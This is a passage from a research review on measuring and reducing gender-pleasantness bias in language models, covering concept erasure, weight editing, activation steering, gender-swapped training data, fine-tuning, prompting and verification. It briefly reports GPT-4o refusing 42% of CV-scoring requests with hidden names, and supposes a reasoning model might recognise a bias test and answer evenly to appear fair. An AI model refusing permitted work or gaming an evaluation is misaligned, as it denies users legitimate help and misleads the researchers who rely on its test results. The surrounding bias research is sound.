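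But a small neural network, which can combine coordinates in nonlinear ways, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The neighbours of occupation words also still reflected those words' original gender lean, though the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Ravfogel and colleagues claim protection only against linear classifiers.

Removing a single well-chosen direction may be enough to protect against linear classifiers. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed one direction, computed from the average vectors of the two groups, and found about as much protection as with 35 rounds of repeated projection. The single projection also changed the vectors of other words less, although repeated projection gave better WEAT scores.

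### Least-squares concept erasure

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than guessing at telling groups apart if and only if the groups have the same average vector. If the averages μ_f and μ_m are equal, the valence gap is zero along every valence direction, so researchers can remove the gap without first identifying a particular direction.

Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. For two groups, their formula simplifies to

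x′ = x − [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)] δ.

Here δ is μ_f − μ_m, μ is the average of all the vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The fraction estimates how male or female a vector is, giving less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot. The formula then moves the vector along δ by that amount. In the two-dimensional example, both words would move to their midpoint, (0, 0.3), which removes the difference in valence but also the difference in gender.

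The guarantee applies to the averages of the vectors used to calculate the edit, at the layer where researchers apply it. New gender terms or sentences may still show a gap. A WEAT may also show one, because cosine similarity divides by each vector's length, so two groups with equal average vectors can still differ in average similarity.

Both research teams tested their methods on the vectors that BERT's final layer produces for short biographies from the web. A classifier predicted each person's profession from the edited vector. For each profession, the classifier correctly identified some share of the men and some share of the women. The gender gap in the table is a type of average of the difference between these two shares across professions.

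| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |

Both methods roughly halved the gap, and LEACE reduced accuracy less. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158, probably because the vectors for men and women can have equal averages over all the biographies and still differ within a profession, for example between male and female nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues addressed this by training each of their gender classifiers on a single profession. A similar problem could arise with valence, because "woman" and "man" might have equal valence on average but differ in sentences about work or violence.

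An edit to the last layer also leaves the earlier layers unchanged. To erase a concept throughout a model, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to each layer in turn, starting with the first, because every edit changes what the next layer receives. They tested this on parts of speech. In the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, the erasure raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Erasing gender, a much narrower concept, would probably do less damage, but they did not test this.

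### Nonlinear information

A nonlinear classifier can still recover gender when the male and female words have equal averages. For example, suppose that in one dimension all the male words are at 0, half the female words are at −1, and the other half are at 1. Both groups average 0, but distance from 0 separates them perfectly.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifiers in repeated projection with neural networks. Each network's gradients show how a small change to a vector would affect the prediction, and the method uses them to move the vector to a point where the network can no longer predict the vector's group. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any general method can stop every nonlinear classifier from predicting the group without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data was produced.

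*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also tests erased vectors with nonlinear classifiers. It describes a variant of LEACE called SPLINCE, which gives the same protection against linear classifiers but preserves the covariance between the vectors and a label that matters for a task. If that label were human pleasantness ratings, SPLINCE might erase gender without weakening the valence of words like "love" and "vomit".

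### Editing a model's weights

The methods above change vectors after a model has computed them. Another option is to change the weights that produce those vectors. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2024) showed that editing less than 0.5% of BERT's weights can change its gender associations.

They first trained two further versions of BERT on Wikipedia sentences that were identical except for their gender terms. One version saw stereotypical pairings, such as women with childcare and men with programming, and the other saw the reverse. The researchers then repeatedly removed the smallest weights from both versions. Some weights survived in only one of them, and these became the candidates for editing. For each such weight θ in the model under repair, the edit is

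θ′ = θ + α (θ_ref − θ),

where θ_ref is the same weight in the other version. If θ is 0.2 and θ_ref is 0.1, α = 1 gives 0.1 and α = 2 gives 0.

Setting α to 2 removed the association completely, according to a WEAT on the arts and science. Editing the same number of random weights had little or no effect. Most edits made the model only slightly worse at predicting text, and its scores on two language tasks fell by about one percent at most. However, deleting the weights that differed most between the two versions seriously damaged the model.

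The edits may not change associations outside the training word lists. Before editing, the two versions had opposite WEAT results (0.93 and −0.75), because the test used many of the words from the special training. On StereoSet, a broader stereotype test where 50 is neutral, they scored almost the same (61.0 and 58.9). Lutz and colleagues did not test pleasantness. To do so, researchers could train one version on sentences that pair female terms with pleasant words and male terms with unpleasant ones, and the other on the reverse. They would then need to test the edited model with pleasant words absent from that training.

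### Steering a model as it runs

Steering changes a model's internal vectors, or activations, without changing its weights. *BiasGym* (2025) gets a steering vector by comparing the activations for stereotyped paragraphs with those for unbiased versions, then adds it to the activations at a layer chosen with the help of a classifier. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) steers along the main direction in which the activations for such pairs differ, with adjustable strength.

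Steering can also reveal unequal treatment. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) moves a model's activations step by step along a direction from feminine to masculine and checks whether its decisions change. This tests whether the model's representation of gender affects a decision, even when the prompt doesn't state a person's gender.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) applies activation editing to hiring. When prompts included realistic details, such as a company's culture or instructions to be selective, models that had seemed fair in simpler tests showed differences of up to 12% by race and gender. The paper's edit has the same form as the narrower edit in the two-dimensional example. It shifts an activation's projection on a concept direction to a chosen value instead of zero. The direction represents race or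 gender, so the edit makes the model's representations of candidates alike in that respect. It does not specifically equalize how strongly the model associates men and women with pleasantness.

Steering to erase a concept is closely related to LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two are the same if the activations average zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally. Real activations are far from meeting these conditions, since a few coordinates often dominate them. Projecting out the difference between two group averages still makes the averages equal, but it changes the activations more than necessary.

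Changing what a model writes about gender is easier than removing the original gender from its activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compared several ways of switching gender in Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. The table shows how often the model then preferred words of the new gender, and how accurately newly trained classifiers could recover the original gender and the person's profession.

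| Edit | New gender preferred | Original gender recovered | Profession recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.1% | 56.2% |
| Matching the averages | 81.4% | 93.8% | 56.2% |
| Adding a steering vector | 92.6% | 99.3% | 56.2% |
| MiMiC, an earlier method | 90.2% | 89.1% | 54.4% |
| The paper's nonlinear method | 99.2% | 63.3% | 49.5% |

Adding a steering vector usually switched the gender of the preferred words but made the original gender easier to recover, possibly because the edit overshot. For example, if male activations are at −1 and female ones at 1, adding 4 to the male ones and subtracting 4 from the female ones puts them at 3 and −3, so the two groups change sides but end up further apart. The nonlinear method hid the original gender best but reduced accuracy on professions by 6.7 points. When the model wrote longer text, a modified version of the method removed all the observed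 markers of the original gender with almost no loss of fluency or information about profession.

*Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) counts several completions as successes because they are less stereotypical after steering, but some make little sense. One model continued "Women are not suitable for" with "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be". Tan and colleagues, cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), found that a steering vector that works on some inputs can fail or have the opposite effect on others. Average results can therefore hide prompts where steering makes the treatment of men and women less equal.

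These steering studies concern stereotypes, hiring, professions and gendered words, and do not establish whether steering can make a model associate men and women equally with pleasantness. To find out, researchers could apply the narrower edit to the activations for gender terms, setting both groups to the same value along a valence direction. They would need to check that the model still represented "sister" as female and "love" as pleasant, and that the gap between the groups did not reappear in later layers.

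## Reducing the association through training data, fine-tuning and prompts

A model learns its associations from its training text, so developers can try to change them by changing that text. They can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and users can add instructions to the prompt. These methods have reduced gender bias in some experiments and left it unchanged or increased it in others. Most of the experiments concern occupations, stereotypes or hiring, so they are only indirect evidence about pleasantness.

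### Swapping gender in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a gender-swapped copy of each sentence to the training text. A program uses a list of paired terms, such as "she" and "he" or "sister" and "brother", and often a list of paired names, to replace each listed term in a sentence with its partner. For example, the copy of "Grace was a delightful guest, and everyone liked her" might be "Henry was a delightful guest, and everyone liked him".

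After the program adds a copy of each sentence with the genders swapped, "delightful" occurs equally often with "her" and "him", as does every other word. Suppose a collection of text describes women pleasantly in 30 sentences and unpleasantly in 10, and men pleasantly in 20 and unpleasantly in 25. Then 75% of the sentences about women are pleasant, compared with 44% of those about men. With the copies added, each gender has 50 pleasant sentences and 35 unpleasant ones, so both are at 59%. Both genders also appear equally often, which removes the masculine default.

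Swapping gendered words averages the tone of text about women and men, but it doesn't remove hostile text. Some web pages lead GloVe to place "girls" near sexual slurs. Adding swapped copies of those pages would place "boys" near the slurs too and leave "girls" there.

Some swaps also produce nonsense. "She was six months pregnant" becomes "He was six months pregnant", and Henry VIII's six wives become six husbands. With kinship terms, the program has to change every linked word. If it changes only the pronoun in "her husband", the result is "his husband", which changes a heterosexual couple into a gay one. Developers can exclude such sentences, but those sentences then keep their original tone.

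Swapping the gender in a sentence takes many more changes in languages with grammatical gender. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, 2020) uses an example in which "My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work" is changed to be about a father. A program has to replace one word in English but four in German, where "Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau" becomes "Mein Vater, der Feuerwehrmann".

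### BERT before and after gender-swapped training

Bartl and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 4,454 Wikipedia passages after swapping the gender terms and first names in them, without keeping the originals. The passages came from a collection for testing how well programs interpret pronouns. Before and after fine-tuning, they used Kurita and colleagues' score to measure how much naming a job raised or lowered the probability of words such as "he" or "mother". The 60 jobs came from US employment statistics. A positive number in the table means that the job made the word more likely.

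| Jobs | Female words, before | Female words, after | Male words, before | Male words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held mostly by men | −0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Held mostly by women | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.68 | −0.14 |

The gap between female and male words shrank from 0.99 to 0.08 for jobs held mostly by men, and from 1.18 to 0.50 for jobs held mostly by women. For balanced jobs, the gap reversed, from 0.40 towards men to 0.13 towards women. Bartl and colleagues suspect that the swapped text contained slightly more female words and names than male ones. They did not fine-tune a second copy of BERT on the unswapped passages, which were already balanced between men and women, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the swapping.

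The method failed in German before any fine-tuning. Female words scored about 2.1 and male words about 1.4 for all three groups of jobs. The scores reflected grammar rather than stereotypes, because a title such as "Feuerwehrfrau" (female firefighter) already reveals the person's gender.

### Five methods compared

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared swapping with four other methods. Two of them, sentence projection and repeated nullspace projection, edit vectors as the previous section described. Dropout trains the model further while randomly disabling more of its connections than usual. While the model writes, Self-Debias gives it a prompt that invites discriminatory text, identifies which words become more likely, and lowers their probability in the real answer.

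The table shows the results for gender in BERT and GPT-2. The association test is the SEAT, and its effect sizes are averaged as absolute values. StereoSet measures how often a model gives a stereotypical sentence a higher probability than an anti-stereotypical one, so 50% is neutral. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | SEAT, BERT | SEAT, GPT-2 | StereoSet, BERT | StereoSet, GPT-2 | Perplexity, GPT-2 |
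|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.11 | 60.3% | 62.7% | 30.2 |
| Swapping | 0.72 | 0.48 | 59.6% | 64.0% | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 0.77 | 0.48 | 60.7% | 63.4% | 37.4 |
| Repeated projection | 0.20 | 0.12 | 57.3% | 60.2% | 42.5 |
| Sentence projection | 0.43 | 0.25 | 59.4% | 56.1% | 65.5 |
| Self-Debias | – | – | 59.3% | 60.8% | 31.9 |

Swapping increased the measured association in both models. In GPT-2, dropout increased it by the same amount, although dropout doesn't change the text. Both methods involved extra training on Wikipedia, which is a more likely cause of the increase than the swapping. GPT-2's original score of 0.11 is also unreliable, because cosine similarity works poorly on its vectors.

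Meade and colleagues rate Self-Debias the strongest method because it lowered stereotype scores for race and religion as well as gender and did little damage to the models' language ability. However, it leaves a model's vectors unchanged, so any difference in valence between "woman" and "man" would remain.

A model's stereotype score can improve because the model has become worse at predicting language. On StereoSet, a model that chose sentences at random would get the ideal score of 50%. Sentence projection brought GPT-2 closest to 50%, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity. On a small test of religious stereotypes, the same method moved GPT-2 from 62.9% to 35.2%, which is further from neutral than before.

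The methods that change a model did little harm to its performance on practical language tasks once it was fine-tuned further. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn what a task requires. If so, it could also relearn an association between gender and pleasantness from the new data.

### Training for consistent answers

Swapping names during fine-tuning may be too weak to change what a model learned earlier. In *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, An (2025) took multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and added copies with names from different groups, making the training set about 16 times larger. BERT still treated the groups differently after fine-tuning on this larger set. An concludes that the bias comes mainly from pretraining.

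An then fine-tuned a larger language model with a direct penalty for giving different answers when only the name changes. The model read a biography and predicted the person's occupation. In general, such a method minimizes a quantity like

L = L_task + λ D(p₁, p₂).

L_task penalizes wrong answers, p₁ and p₂ are the model's predictions for two names, D measures how much they differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for that difference. Suppose that for a nurse's biography the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.8 with the name Alice and 0.5 with the name Bob. If D is the squared difference, the penalty is 0.09λ, and training pushes the two probabilities together. L_task is necessary because a model that gave "nurse" a probability of 0.1 for both names would avoid this penalty while still predicting the occupation badly.

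The method made occupation predictions fairer and slightly more accurate, while other debiasing methods made them less accurate. It also preserved the model's ability to answer questions. But results on other fairness tests were mixed, so making a model more consistent about jobs may not make it more consistent about pleasantness or blame.

*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make answers more alike when prompts differ only in gender. On eight of its finance questions, the scores for male and female versions did not differ significantly before training. After training, the gap was smaller on four questions and larger on four. Because there was no clear bias to begin with, these results can show little about whether the training reduces it.

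### Instructions and hidden names in hiring

Companies that use a commercial model usually cannot retrain it, but they can change its input. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested two such changes on the five models in their Japanese hiring study, most of which had favoured female names. The first was an instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements.

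The effect size in favour of women fell from 0.38 to 0.29 in GPT-4o, from 0.31 to 0.24 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.15 to 0.08 in DeepSeek-V3. The preference remained significant in Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the effect size had been 0.34. In Llama 3.3 70B, the effect size rose from 0.07 to 0.13 and became significant, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the rise could be chance.

Across all five models, the instruction changed the advantage for women by an estimated −0.023 points on the ten-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.068 to 0.021). The advantage had been 0.162 points, so even the largest reduction in that interval would remove less than half of it. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording, and another might work better.

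The second intervention was a program that replaced each name with a placeholder. In Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama, this removed 0.135 points of a 0.139-point advantage. This was almost guaranteed, because the male and female versions of each CV became identical. Even with identical CVs, the scores differed in 17% of comparisons. The researchers left out GPT-4o because it refused 42% of the requests with hidden names.

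Hiding names leaves the model's preference in place. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a study in which details such as hobbies and languages still influenced a model's ratings after the researchers removed the names. To prevent this, a company would have to hide every such clue, and some of them may be relevant to the job.

A model can also strongly favour women despite an instruction meant to reduce bias. With one of the prompts Gerszberg and colleagues designed for this, Llama 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

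### Reasoning before answering

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* tested whether this reduces bias on Bai and colleagues' word-pairing test. Each model completed 15 tests of stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, 50 times each, with and without reasoning. A score of 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum.

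| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning reduced the score by about 70% in Claude but made no significant difference in Gemini or Llama. The drop for OpenAI's models is harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 and o3 may differ in relevant ways besides reasoning. The association of men with careers and women with family fell more than almost any other. The gender tests did not include pleasantness.

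A separate experiment used words unrelated to social groups. People rate "cause" and "restore" as about equally neutral, but "cause" often appears with words such as "damage", and "restore" with words such as "peace". Without reasoning, the models tended to pair words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change this tendency in any model.

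The paper suggests that reasoning lets a model apply values from its training, which discourage social stereotypes but don't concern the word "cause". This is plausible, but the non-social experiment was a single test with far fewer runs than the 15 social ones combined, so it could have missed a small reduction. A model that reasons might also notice that it is taking a bias test and divide the words evenly. In that case, an equal split of the pleasant words between "woman" and "man" would not show that the model treats women and men equally elsewhere.

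### Choosing a target

Before correcting a model, developers have to decide what result they want. In Bartl and colleagues' results, the fine-tuned model still associated jobs held mostly by women more strongly with female words, by 0.50, but was almost neutral on jobs held mostly by men. A developer who wants equal associations would see the 0.50 as remaining bias, while one who wants the model to reflect the workforce would object to the near-neutral result, since women hold at most 3.3% of those male-dominated jobs.

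*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) fine-tunes a model's output probabilities towards a distribution that the developer explicitly chooses. Gadhia and colleagues compare their model with US employment figures but say that models should not necessarily match those figures.

A developer could aim for a model that associates "woman" and "man" equally with pleasantness, or for one that matches human ratings. Matching human ratings would suit a model that researchers use to study attitudes or to predict how readers will react to a text. But the human preference for women varies between countries and groups of raters, so the developer would have to choose whose ratings to match.

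Equal treatment in decisions is a better target than equal valence for a model that scores CVs or gives advice. Such a model should give the same CV the same score and judge the same conduct the same way, whatever the person's gender. Equal valence doesn't guarantee this, and a model could treat people equally even if its vectors placed "woman" closer to pleasant words. Changing a person's gender can change relevant facts, for instance in a dispute about pregnancy, so tests should use cases in which gender is irrelevant.

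### Whether training has overcorrected

Attempts to correct bias against women could have produced the verdicts that now favour them. Developers train chat models on example answers and on comparisons between better and worse answers. If reviewers rejected 10 in 100 harsh verdicts on women as sexist, but only 2 in 100 equally harsh verdicts on men, training on their choices would tend to make a model more lenient with women, even if it had treated both sexes equally before. If the model had started with a bias against women, the same training could push it past equal treatment and into favouring them.

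*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for factors that influence models' decisions without appearing in their stated reasoning. Across six models and three tasks, it found 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. The direction of these biases fits overcorrection, which the paper names as a possible cause but has no direct evidence for.

Comparisons of models before and after post-training give partial support. *SPAGBias* (2026) examined which gender models associate with different places. Before instruction tuning, Llama 3 8B strongly associated all of the places with men, and afterwards it shifted towards women for some of them. But associating a place with women is not a favourable judgement of them, and the original association with men may just have been a masculine default. Gadhia and colleagues found that fine-tuning made stories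 about women more positive relative to those about men, though they gave the base model a different prompt.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) counts against a simple version of the explanation. It tested five reward models, which developers use to score a chat model's answers during training, and found no shared direction of gender bias among them, even though their training data partly overlapped. If people's preferences consistently rewarded answers that favour women, the reward models should all lean that way. The paper suggests that the lean depends largely on the individual training run. It tested pronouns and occupations, so reward models might still agree about blame or hiring.

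In the Japanese study, the preference for women was about as strong for doctors (0.22) and finance managers (0.21) as for nurses (0.17) and secretaries (0.26). If the preference were a correction for sexism, it might be strongest in jobs where women are scarce.

Post-training may change how strongly a model expresses an association without replacing the association. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) studied stereotypes in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. The researchers disrupted the part of a sentence that names a person or group, then restored one internal state at a time to measure how much of the stereotyped preference returned. The same locations mattered before and after post-training, and a base model's states restored the preference in the post-trained version about as well as that version's own states did. Post-training changed the strength of the stereotypes only modestly.

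No study here shows that overcorrection caused the pro-female verdicts. *Biases in the Blind Spot* proposes comparing a base model with a post-trained version whose training data are otherwise identical, to see whether post-training as a whole is responsible. To test overcorrection specifically, researchers could post-train the same base model twice, once with and once without the examples that discourage sexism, and give both versions the same conflicts and CVs.

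### How to verify a fix

A fix may work only on the words that developers used to build it. If the swapped pairs included "mother" and "father", the test should use other pairs, such as "aunt" and "uncle", along with pleasant and unpleasant words not used in the training. It should also include names matched for frequency and number of tokens. When An used names absent from the fine-tuning data to test versions of BERT debiased by swapping, dropout or projection, the models' error patterns still separated male names from female ones.

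Tests should cover both vectors and behaviour, since An and colleagues found that the vectors of names only partly predict how a model treats them. Two tests of behaviour can also disagree. The reward model ArmoRM-8B showed almost no gender preference on a test of pronouns and occupations, but it had the strongest preference for stereotypical sentences on StereoSet among the five reward models. For pleasantness, researchers could measure the valence of gender terms, ratings of likability, scores for CVs and verdicts in conflicts. Each test needs several wordings, because adding an explicit instruction to the pronoun test changed between 9% and 32% of the reward models' decisions.

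Researchers should report the direction of the association as well as its size, because an average that ignores direction shows no change if a model goes from favouring men by 0.4 to favouring women by 0.4. They should also fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same text without the swaps, to separate the effect of the swaps from that of extra training. Finally, they should check that the corrected model still predicts text well and still places pleasant words such as "love" far from unpleasant ones such as "vomit".

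Finally, a difference may fail to reach statistical significance only because the test was too small. To guard against this, researchers can decide in advance how large a gap they would accept, such as 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, and require the whole confidence interval to lie within that distance of zero. The Japanese study's interval extended about 0.04 points either side of its estimate. With the same precision, an estimated gap of zero would pass this test, but a gap of 0.02 would fail because its interval would reach about 0.06.
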